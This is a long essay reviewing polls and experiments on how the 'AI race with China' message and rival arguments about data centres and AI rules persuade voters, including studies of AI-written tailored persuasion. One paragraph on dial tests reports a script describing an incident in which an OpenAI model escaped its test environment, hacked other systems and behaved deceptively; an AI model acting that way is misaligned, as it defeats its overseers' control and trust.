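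Messages can still backfire. In one experiment, college students drank more after a forceful message against drinking than after a gentle one. But the experiment compared the two messages only with each other, so the forceful one may not have made students drink more than they would have with no message. People can also defy a message about alcohol by having a drink, but few have such an immediate way to defy a message about the AI race.

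Researchers can detect backfire only in groups, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of people lowered their estimates after reading an argument that should have raised them. Many may have answered a little differently the second time. People changed their answers most often when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

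### Disliking a message and still moving towards it

A message can give people a reason to agree and also annoy them. Suppose researchers randomly divide people into three groups:

| (invented figures) | Angry at the message | Want faster AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | – | 40% |
| Choice-respecting race message | 10% | 45% |
| Forceful race message | 25% | 43% |

The forceful message made more people angry and persuaded fewer. A researcher who compared only the two messages would find that forceful wording lowered support by 2 points, and might report a backfire. But support after the forceful message was still 3 points higher than with no message. That gain could mean that the facts about China won over 5% of the audience while the tone put off 2%, or that most people became slightly more favourable despite some irritation.

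Czarnek and Kossowska cite a meta-analysis which found that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change worked on both the left and the right, even though they may have caused more reactance on the right. In their own final experiment, a message about vaccine safety may have increased reactance, but they found no evidence that this made it less effective.

Persuasion and irritation could also cancel each other out. This might explain why the nationalist message in the 2018 arms race experiment had no clear effect, although it could equally have left nearly everyone unmoved. Asking people whether the message had angered them or tried to limit their choices would have helped distinguish these explanations. Those questions would need to come after the policy questions, because asking people whether a message is manipulative may make them suspicious of it.

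A message can win support for a policy and still do damage that a survey question about the policy wouldn't detect. In the outreach experiment, the people who disliked open persuasion also said they would avoid future campaigns. A forceful race advertisement might gain a company a few points of support for its position but leave fewer people willing to listen to its next advertisement.

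## Message tests run by campaigns and pollsters

Campaigns often pay pollsters to test a message on voters before spending money to spread it. Several such tests from 2026 included a race narrative about AI, or something close to one, and it generally did worse than arguments about jobs or moral responsibility. But most of these tests recorded what people thought of a message, and people are bad at judging whether a message has changed their minds.

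### How the tests work

In a *paired comparison*, people see two arguments and pick the stronger one. Nine arguments make 36 possible pairs, and the pollster reports how often each argument won. Every pairing has one winner and one loser, so the win rates average 50% if all the arguments appear equally often. Win rates rank the arguments but don't show whether any of them works, since nine effective arguments could get the same scores as nine ineffective ones.

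In a *dial test*, people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't, so the pollster can see which sentences pleased or annoyed the group. But the ratings don't show whether people believe an argument or just enjoy the phrasing. People who want AI to slow down might still turn the dial up at a line about American greatness.

Pollsters also show people real statements without naming the speaker and ask whether they agree. This keeps opinions of the speaker out of the answers, but voters normally know who is talking, so a statement that does well anonymously may do worse with a politician's name on it.

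### Nine arguments for data centres

Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between a race narrative and competing arguments. The poll of 1,017 registered voters, conducted on 14–15 July, used paired comparisons to test nine arguments for building data centres. In May the think tank had instead tested eight arguments by reading each one out and asking whether it made people more or less likely to support construction. The table shows the arguments with a published score from both months.

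| Argument for data centres | May: "more likely" minus "less likely" | July: share of pairings won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue-collar jobs that can't move abroad | +35 | 65% |
| Economic growth | +31 | 60% |
| The "truth" about water and power use | +37 | 57% |
| Lower prices | +33 | 57% |
| The AI arms race with China | +30 | 40% |
| Americans' data stored in China | +24 | 39% |
| Everyday uses, such as streaming and email | +26 | 34% |

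The arms race argument trailed the jobs argument by 5 points in May and 25 points in July, but the change in question format could explain the wider gap even if opinion stayed the same. In May, someone who slightly preferred the jobs argument could say that both arguments made them more likely to support data centres. In July, the same person had to choose one and would have chosen jobs. Forced choices turn small preferences into large gaps, so although the July result is good evidence of how the arguments rank, it is a poor measure of how much more persuasive one is than another.

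The Rainey Center says that all three national security arguments finished at the bottom, but only two of them concern China. The third is about everyday uses, which is odd to count as national security if the wording was similar to the May version, which was about television and email.

The Rainey Center's advice changed between February and May. After its February survey, it wrote that support "crystallizes" when people see data centres as national infrastructure in competition with China. But only 32% of voters in that survey wanted to make building at home easier, even after reading that companies might otherwise build in China. By May the Center was recommending the China argument as an addition to economic ones, because the argument "still carries real weight" but couldn't win the debate alone.

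The data storage result is the most surprising. In May, 66% of voters said it was extremely or very important to keep Americans' personal data out of data centres in China and other adversary countries. Yet the argument that people's photos and passwords would be within the Chinese government's reach scored lowest that month, and in July it lost more pairings than it won in every group of voters, including Republicans. Perhaps people didn't believe that their photos would go to China if an American county turned down a data centre. A widespread fear can still make a weak argument if people doubt its connection to the policy. The same could be true of the arms race, since many people who want America to lead in AI may not think that one more data centre will decide the race.

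The Rainey Center wants data centres built and recommends powering them with clean energy. Grantable's *Joseph Rainey Center for Public Policy*, which compiles tax filings, lists the United States Energy Foundation as the Center's largest recorded funder. The foundation, a clean energy grant-maker, gave it $1.4 million between 2020 and 2024. The filings don't show who paid for these polls. But neither interest gives the Center an obvious reason to make the China argument look weak, and the Center had praised that argument in February, so the poor July result is more believable.

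In a June report, Climate Power (2026), a sponsor with different aims that campaigns on climate change, also found that voters thought well-paid local jobs were the most convincing reason to support a data centre in their community. Their greatest concern was the effect on utility bills.

Politicians often combine the race argument with others, which makes its effect harder to measure. In *Views of AI and data centers*, a poll of 1,000 registered voters for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025) tested two replies to the argument that more data centres would boost the economy, create local jobs and keep America competitive with countries like China. The reply that construction should go ahead with protections for consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for the reply that America should slow or stop construction.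 Opponents of the combined argument therefore did better by accepting its aim and adding conditions, but the poll doesn't show whether mentioning China helped or hurt the argument.

### Anonymous quotations

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank focused on marriage and family life, tested five quotations from well-known people. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Respondents read the quotations in random order without the speakers' names. The percentages are for voters nationally.

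| Speaker | Statement in brief | Agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must practise moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | America must help its companies win and cut red tape | 35% |
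| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Sacks's statement is the closest to a race narrative. It said the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win", remove red tape and have the most AI infrastructure. Among respondents, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% took neither side. Toscano and Stone take this as a sign that Americans are sceptical of accelerating AI, but "lukewarm" would be more accurate, since agreement exceeded disagreement by 14 points. Andreessen's statement was the divisive one, with 31% disagreeing.

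The 25-point gap between Sacks and the pope doesn't show that voters prefer morality to winning. The pope asked developers to build systems that reflect justice and respect for life, which is hard to oppose and requires no sacrifice from the reader. Sacks asked for three things, and someone who wants American companies to win might still oppose cutting red tape. He also named no rival in the quotation, so it lacked the part of the race narrative meant to frighten people. A fairer test would have compared his statement with an equally specific demand, such as a law requiring safety tests.

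The institute has campaigned against *preemption*, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI, and ran three polls on the subject in 2025. It also has a $550,000 grant for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) announced the grant in July, six months after the survey came out, so the grant may be unrelated to the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as they could, and that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. That is slightly reassuring, though people who leave comments on surveys tend to have strong views. When a survey uses quotations, the choice of quotations probably matters more than the wording of the questions.

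### Candidates for and against AI companies

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment. Each person read about one candidate in their district, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, who supported one of three policies: laws making AI companies liable for harms to children, laws limiting state regulation of AI, or faster permits for power plants that serve AI data centres. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

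Liability for harms to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters on both sides reacted badly to limits on state regulation, and supporting such limits hurt Republican candidates. It did not hurt Republican candidates elsewhere. Harris voters strongly opposed Democratic candidates who wanted faster permits for power plants, while Republicans had mixed reactions.

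Toscano and Stone's conclusion that no position in favour of AI wins votes is slightly too strong, because they also report that Republicans in Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who would limit state regulation. But this difference between states is uncertain. The sample was divided among 36 combinations (three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states), an average of about 170 people each, and it was spread unevenly because most of the states with larger samples were Republican. They also added the three-way grouping of states after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere.

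The experiment tested two policies that people often defend with a race narrative, but it didn't test the narrative itself, because none of the candidates gave a reason for their position. A Republican who said that fifty sets of state rules would help China win might have lost fewer votes in Republican states, or voters might have disliked the policy just as much. Giving that reason to a random half of the people who read about the policy would have shown which was true.

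### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in late July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The report does not name a client or give group sizes. It mainly concludes that a particular script wins support for AI safety rules, and it calls the case for rapid progress the opposition's, so the client presumably wanted regulation.

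Conservatives were more worried than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of AI chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, even though this fear is usually used to argue for racing. The script in favour of safety rules also called for stronger export controls on AI chips, which participants supported along with five other measures. Fear of China can therefore help a campaign for regulation, provided that the regulation also constrains China.

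The two rounds gave different reasons to worry about AI. In July the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the script instead described an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect and that people stopped seeing the risks as implausible.

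That may be right, but the August script changed in other ways too. It added an acknowledgement that AI risks sound like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. There was also no group that heard neither script. Many participants were hearing about the incident for the first time, so the story may become less persuasive once it is widely known.

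The finding about executives fits the Rainey Center's July poll, in which the most believable advocates for data centres were family members, farmers and landowners, and small business owners. All the institutions it tested had weak credibility. Company executives are among the main people telling the race narrative, and neither test suggests they are its best messengers. But Engagious tested executives warning about AI, and conservatives may find them more credible when they warn about China.

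Participants also disliked the script for rapid progress. They doubted its claims about longer lives, more food and a richer economy, and they didn't believe AI would solve its own energy problem. Altman's hopeful statement about science did better in Toscano and Stone's survey, perhaps because it made no promises specific enough to doubt. Engagious doesn't mention a race with China among the script's weak arguments, so these tests show how worries about China affected the case for safety rules, but not how well a race narrative performs.

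### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The Rainey Center's May poll and the candidate experiment both depended on people knowing whether something had made them "more or less likely" to give their support. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) tested how well people answer such questions. They found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018, most often about a candidate's positions.

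To say accurately how information changed their view, people have to compare what they think now with what they would have thought without it. Many seem to answer an easier question instead, which is whether they like the candidate or policy. Graham and Coppock call this *response substitution*.

Graham and Coppock used the example of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also ran an experiment in which a random group read about Cornish without the accusation. Contrary to these answers, the accusation reduced Republicans' support by about two points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats, who already had little support for him.

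In a second example, people read a list of what was in Trump's 2017 tax law. Republicans mostly said the list made them more supportive of the law, and Democrats mostly said it made them less supportive. But the experiment found small effects in both parties, and neither could be distinguished from zero.

Across ten pieces of information and two parties, people's reports of how their views had changed pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons. These reports are therefore a poor guide to which way people's views moved. The result doesn't show that people reliably get the direction wrong, because many of the true effects were probably close to zero, and the direction an experiment finds is then partly luck. The later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* makes four corrections and leaves this result unchanged. Barari et al. (2025), who studied reactions to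 Trump's indictments, describe the usual error as exaggeration in the direction people already lean, with supporters reporting more support and opponents more opposition.

Response substitution could explain part of the +30 that the arms race argument scored in May, since voters who already wanted more data centres could have said "more likely" just to register their support. But it can't explain the whole score, because 48% of voters in that poll had an unfavourable view of data centres and only 29% a favourable one. If everyone had reported their existing opinion, all eight arguments would have scored below zero. Some people may have treated the question as asking whether the argument was a reason for or against building. They would then have said "more likely" to an argument for data centres even if it hadn't changed their minds.

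The candidate experiment has the same weakness, which Toscano and Stone partly accept when they advise taking the answers with a grain of salt. They also call the results "genuine causal estimates", but the experiment only estimates effects on what people said about their votes. A Harris voter might say "less likely" about any Republican. Comparing two positions held by candidates of the same party removes some of this distortion, because it affects both answers, so those comparisons are more reliable than the raw scores.

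Paired comparisons avoid asking voters whether an argument changed their views, but they also don't measure whether it did. A voter could pick the jobs argument over the arms race argument every time and still oppose data centres. Another might already support data centres because of China, and would pick the arms race argument without being any more persuaded by it.

Graham and Coppock propose a better question for pollsters who can't run an experiment. They ask people for their current opinion, then what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. This got the direction of the information's effect wrong in only 3 of 20 comparisons. People still guess wrongly about themselves, though, and a randomised comparison remains the best method when nobody has heard the message yet.

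Cost is probably the main reason pollsters don't randomly assign people to separate arguments and a control group more often. If the Rainey Center had divided its 1,017 voters among nine arguments and a control group, each group would have had about 100 people, and the margin of error on each argument's effect would have been around 13 percentage points. Real effects of short messages are usually much smaller than that. Asking everyone about every argument produces precise figures from the same sample, but those figures measure people's opinions of the arguments rather than the arguments' effects.

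### From data centres to AI rules

Most of the race messages in these tests were arguments for building data centres. Researchers disagree about what people think about when they judge a data centre, and whether the results also apply to laws on AI depends partly on the answer.

The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports a randomised experiment comparing data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. The experiment found that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but that their views of data centres reflected their views of AI companies. The institute takes America's side in what its website calls "the arms race of the 21st century", and it treats public support as a resource that America needs to win.

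Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a survey of 1,000 Americans for Harvard's Salata Institute, reached the opposite conclusion. He thinks people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects nearby, "as a mix of benefits and burdens". YouGov conducted the survey in November 2025, before much of the public argument about data centres, so both findings could have been right when they were made.

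Later polling suggests that opinions of local data centres and of AI in general can change separately. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable. One possible explanation is that many people already disliked AI and only later connected it with data centre construction near them.

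Climate Power found that voters supported building data centres in the United States by 43% to 34% but opposed building them in their own community by 44% to 35%. Location doesn't matter in the same way for a national law requiring safety tests for AI models, which involves no building site, local water use or work for electricians.

The jobs argument for data centres probably carries over worst to the debate over AI rules. It was the most popular argument in July because construction provides blue-collar work, but in the Rainey Center's May poll 60% of voters thought AI would destroy jobs and 19% thought it would create them. The Center tested three rebuttals, including that AI creates new jobs such as building data centres, and reported that they had little effect. Opponents of strict AI rules would therefore struggle to use the jobs argument, and supporters of those rules could use it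 against them.

This could help the race narrative do better in a debate about AI rules than in one about data centres. It came near the bottom in July partly because it competed with jobs, growth and lower prices. If voters doubt that faster AI development will bring any of those, beating China may be the best remaining argument for it. The race narrative could also do worse, because polls that set the race against safety usually find that more people favour safety, and a rule against dangerous AI addresses safety concerns more directly than refusing to build a data centre does.

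## When tailoring a message to its audience works

In the Rainey Center's July poll, the AI arms race argument lost most of its pairings with other arguments for data centres. A campaign might still benefit from using it only with people who worry about China and talking to everyone else about jobs. A *tailored message* is chosen or worded to fit one audience's values or identity. In experiments on other political subjects, tailored messages have usually worked little better than a good general message, and often worse when the sender misjudged the audience. No published experiment appears to have tested a tailored message about the AI race, so the value of tailoring one has to be inferred.

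### Arguing from the audience's own values

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. Most research on it uses moral foundations theory, in which liberals judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In the best-known experiments, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested arguments on four issues, including universal healthcare, military spending and same-sex marriage. They expected liberals to respond only to arguments about care and fairness, and conservatives only to arguments about the other three values.

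Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, review these experiments and call the findings mixed. They accept that reframing had an effect but think the experiments left open whether conservatives also respond to care and fairness. If conservatives do, a campaign could use one message for both liberals and conservatives.

Jansson and Strimling therefore ran their own test, with 375 people and nine moral issues. For universal healthcare, one argument was that the present system is unfair and poorer people should get medical care too. The other was that it would purify the country of infectious diseases and keep it strong against its enemies. People gave their opinions before and after reading an argument, and a comparison group read none.

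Arguments about care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives. People's own values also predicted which kind of argument moved them. Jansson and Strimling expected small, noisy effects from such short texts, so they pooled the nine issues, which makes the result a poor guide to any single policy. But the result fits a long-run pattern they cite, in which the balance of care and fairness arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed across 74 moral issues and 44 years, while the other values explained little.

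*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* applied the technique to the 2016 presidential election. A loyalty argument against Donald Trump lowered conservatives' support for him more than a fairness argument did. A fairness argument against Hillary Clinton lowered liberals' support for her more than a loyalty argument did. The evidence was weaker in the second of the two studies, where the expected difference between liberals and conservatives was marginally significant on one measure and not significant on the other two.

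A reframed argument may also work because it sounds as if it comes from the listener's own side. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites evidence that both this sense of a shared group and the argument's fit with people's values contribute. For example, a conservative might warm to a patriotic argument for AI safety because it sounds like something a conservative would say. If so, the effect could disappear when a well-known Democrat makes the same argument.

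Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that socially conservative Americans were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars, largely because they saw it as riskier. In the last two of their five experiments, the researchers tested whether morally reframed arguments could reduce this aversion among conservatives, without trying to persuade them that AI was less risky.

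The 2021 finding that Democrats were more positive about AI than Republicans may no longer hold. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, most Republicans had a favourable view of AI and most Democrats an unfavourable one. The questions differed from those used in 2021, so the results don't prove that the parties switched positions. Still, a campaign that relied on the 2021 finding to decide which party's voters needed reassuring about AI could easily have chosen the wrong party.

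### What targeting adds to one good message

Before using one argument for conservatives and another for liberals, a campaign needs to know how much better the two would do than the best single argument. Evidence that an argument suits conservatives better than liberals isn't enough to decide this. MIT News' *Study* (2023) describes how Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues measured the difference in 2022.

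The researchers first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people. Some were about the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and others were about a universal basic income. Each person saw one advertisement or, in the control group, only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. Finally, more than 5,000 new people saw either the advertisement that worked best overall, a random one, the one the model predicted would work best on them, or only the basic information.

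Choosing which advertisement to show people based on one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. For example, if the best single advertisement raised support by 3 points, tailoring would raise it by up to about 5. Using more traits, up to four, added no benefit. The benefit of tailoring varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

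This kind of targeting is expensive because someone has to test every message on thousands of people first. Language models offer a cheaper kind because they can write a new message for each person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to test this approach on 8,587 Americans.

Participants gave details such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Some then read an argument of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of these traits. Others read an argument tailored to someone with different traits, or a generic one written without personal details. The table shows how much each kind of argument changed people's views compared with a control group that read nothing.

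| Issue (effect in percentage points) | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four issues | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Generic messages did best overall, although their lead over correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. Wrongly tailored messages had half the effect of generic ones, a statistically significant difference. Giving GPT-4 more traits to tailor to made no clear difference.

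Of the four issues, sanctions on China are the closest to an AI race, and on that issue the generic message did clearly better than the tailored one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what different groups believe, or may have written for a stereotype. For example, a message that suits the average 60-year-old Republican might irritate the particular one reading it. The participants leaned liberal, so a more conservative sample might have responded differently to messages about China.

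In a much larger test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Models given only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people's opinions by 8.3 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, even though the models knew each person's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it.

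Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to use moral reframing, which was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Telling them to give facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, although the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Moral appeals may have taken up space that facts would have filled. The models also had to choose which values to appeal to, so poor choices could have made the technique look worse than it is.

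Most of the other evidence is similar. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that customised messages did no better than a single generic one. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports that even very fine targeting was not a uniquely powerful way to win support for climate policies, although different groups prefer different policies. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the research overall as mixed, noting in favour of tailoring that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

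Tailoring tends to do better in experiments that ask people to rate messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people found AI-written messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, advertisements matched to people's personalities got slightly higher ratings. Its simulation implies that a typical improvement in the match would move about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 past the middle of the rating scale. But Graham and Coppock's work on such questions showed that finding a message persuasive is different from changing one's mind.

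Effects may also be smaller outside surveys. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of hidden AI persuasion barely changed people's political views.

### Why mistakes are costly

Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience of two equal groups. Message A appeals strongly to group 1 but annoys group 2. Message B works fairly well on both.

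| (invented figures) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A to everyone | +4 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Message B to everyone | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |
| The same, with 20% of people misclassified | +3.6 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| The same, with one third misclassified | +3.3 | +1.7 | +2.5 |

Perfect tailoring gains one point over sending everyone message B. Putting 20% of people in the wrong group removes more than half of that gain, and putting a third there removes all of it. With more than a third misplaced, the campaign would do better to send everyone message B.

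Sending B to someone in group 1 wastes 2 points, while sending A to someone in group 2 wastes 4. A careful campaign would therefore send A only to people who are at least two thirds likely to be in group 1, and B to everyone else.

Tailoring a message to its audience helps only if different messages work best on different groups. If message B works best on every group, the campaign should send B to everyone, however accurately it can sort people. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research finding that such differences are rare, because persuasive political messages tend to move most people in a similar direction and by a similar amount.

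Sorting people by party for a race message isn't very accurate. In Pew Research Center's June poll, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. If a campaign assumed that all Republicans and no Democrats felt this way, and sent the race message only to Republicans and a different message to Democrats, it would be wrong about 46% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, or about 40% of people if the parties were equal in size. With the effects in the table, that error rate would lower the average effect to 2.3 points, slightly worse than message B alone.

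The real effects are unknown, and caring about leadership is only a rough sign that a race message would work, since the people who care most may already agree with it. Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how each advertisement affected each group instead of guessing who held which values. This may be why party was useful in their experiment, while giving GPT-4 up to nine traits did not help. Sorting people by values would probably be harder than sorting them by party, because campaigns can look up many voters' party registration but not their answers to a values questionnaire.

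Tailoring can also fail because the message seems false or reaches the wrong people. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that correctly personalised donation appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies, while appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. One explanation it offers is that people lose interest when a message is plainly meant for someone else.

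People seem to mind being targeted less than being misread. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that advertisements tailored to people's personality kept a persuasive advantage even when shown with pop-up warnings.

A politician's message about the AI race is harder to keep to one audience than a targeted advertisement. If a senator tells veterans that America must beat China and tells a church group that the two countries must work together, a journalist can compare the two speeches. The senator would be safer giving each group different reasons for the same policy. There is some evidence that this can work. Jansson and Strimling describe an experiment in which progressive candidates who used the language of loyalty, authority and purity gained support among conservatives without losing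 it among liberals.

### Jobs and children

The most detailed comparison of AI messages across groups comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction.

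Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most rather than least likely to make them act. As with the Rainey Center's paired comparisons, the scores only rank the messages.

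Jobs was the best-performing theme overall, followed by children. Both outperformed existential risk in every demographic group. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it performed worst in every group is an overstatement.

If messages about jobs and children work best with nearly every group, a campaign for AI rules can send everyone the same message and lose very little by not tailoring it. Groups differed mostly on the other themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest people, those about inequality with people aged 25 to 34, and those about mental health with people aged 35 to 44.

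Differences between audiences are easy to misuse. Trump voters may like a message about weapons more than other people do and still prefer one about jobs, in which case a campaign should send them the jobs message. Trippenbach and colleagues' results for Trump voters are still somewhat relevant to the race narrative because weapons were the only security theme. No theme covered competition with China, so the study can't show where a race message would have ranked.

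The paper also recommends two audiences from a separate June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions, and a statistical method sorted them into 20 segments. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly but worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older, better off and socially progressive, and worry more about society. Of this group, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in war, and 60% thought there was too little regulation of AI.

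Trippenbach and colleagues describe both segments as particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms. This is an inference from what the segments worry about, because the message test came four months later, covered only Americans and reported no results by segment. One could similarly guess that World Guardians would dislike a race message that celebrates military AI. A campaign would also have trouble finding these people, because identifying someone's segment requires their answers to 15 unusual questions.

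### Fairness, rights and justice

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends appealing to a single value, justice, when talking to the whole public about AI. FrameWorks, a Washington think tank that advises nonprofits on communication, surveyed 7,867 American adults in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned each person to read one of several short texts or, in the control group, nothing. It mainly measured whether people understood that AI can be biased and whether they supported rules for AI.

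The second round, with 2,931 people, included messages about values. One was about fairness, meaning that everyone should have what they need to do well. Others were about fundamental rights and about justice, meaning impartial treatment. Two more were about responsibility and blamed either society as a whole or the government for failing to protect the public from harmful AI.

FrameWorks Institute reports that the justice message helped people see how biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes. It published effect sizes only for its explanations and metaphors, so it is unclear how much better the justice message did than messages about fairness or rights. One text compared AI to an echo of society's biases. When the text also mentioned powerful people's control over AI, agreement that biased AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group. Without that mention,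 the difference was 1.75% and not significant.

FrameWorks published no effects by party either. If its survey divided the second round's participants equally among 12 texts and a control group, about 90 Republicans and 110 Democrats read each text, which is too few to detect anything but large differences between the parties.

The fairness, rights and justice messages also shared most of their content. All three said that companies put profit above the public interest and that the harm falls especially on "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and called for corporate accountability. Some conservatives might have liked the appeal to justice but disliked the rest. Wicke and colleagues found that a similar emphasis on minority groups made some White Americans angry. A campaign should therefore test the justice message on Republicans before relying on it for everyone.

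These messages appeal mainly to the moral foundations of care and fairness, which moved both liberals and conservatives in Jansson and Strimling's experiment. That is a reason to expect them to work across parties. But FrameWorks didn't test a message about loyalty to the country, so its report offers no evidence on whether patriotism would have done better with conservatives. The report mentions international competition only as one of the narratives that make AI complicated for ordinary people.

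### Safety as national strength

A campaign for a bill that requires safety tests for the most powerful AI models could argue that untested AI might hurt people. It could instead appeal to national strength, arguing that America leads because its technology works and that an AI system nobody can control would help China. Both arguments support the same policy, but the second draws on the race narrative.

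No published experiment appears to have tested a message like this, so the arguments for and against it are largely inference.

Supporters of presenting AI safety as a way to win can point to Jansson and Strimling's healthcare argument, which also recast a liberal policy as a source of strength against enemies. Arguments of this kind moved conservatives across the nine issues, though that doesn't show that this one did. The approach also suits the many Americans who told Gallup that they want both safety rules and the most advanced AI, because it doesn't make them choose between the two.

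Some evidence also suggests that accepting an opponent's aim can work. Examples include the replies about data centres that Cousens and colleagues tested and the call for chip export controls in Engagious's safety script.

The main objection is that the message reinforces the race description it relies on, by telling people that AI is a contest with China and that what matters is winning. People who support safety tests to help beat China may drop them as soon as a politician says the tests are letting China catch up. Trump made roughly that argument in response to the proposed slowdown in September 2026. It gives people less reason to change their minds if they support the tests because AI might harm children. The message could also make it harder to argue later for an agreement with China. And if Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right that race talk can encourage governments to race, a successful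 safety campaign could increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

The harm from one more race message is uncertain. Most Americans have already heard of the race, so a safety campaign that repeats the idea may have little further effect, and the nationalist message in GovAI's 2018 experiment had no clear effect on support for cooperating with China. But the warnings about China that Yeung and Xu tested made supporters of both parties more hawkish.

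A stronger reason for caution is that the recast message may not be needed. Jansson and Strimling found that conservatives also respond to care and fairness, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did better than messages about existential risk in every group. If a plain message about protecting children does nearly as well with Republicans as one about beating China, a campaign would gain little from using the China message and would take on its risks. The recast message makes most sense for a small audience that already sees AI as a race, such as a committee on military affairs, because it would do the least new harm there.

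Campaigners could also appeal to national pride without naming a rival. They could say that Americans expect their planes and medicines to be safe and should expect the same of their AI. This message draws on loyalty to the country without requiring anyone to lose. It might persuade conservatives as well as a message that names China, or it might persuade them less.

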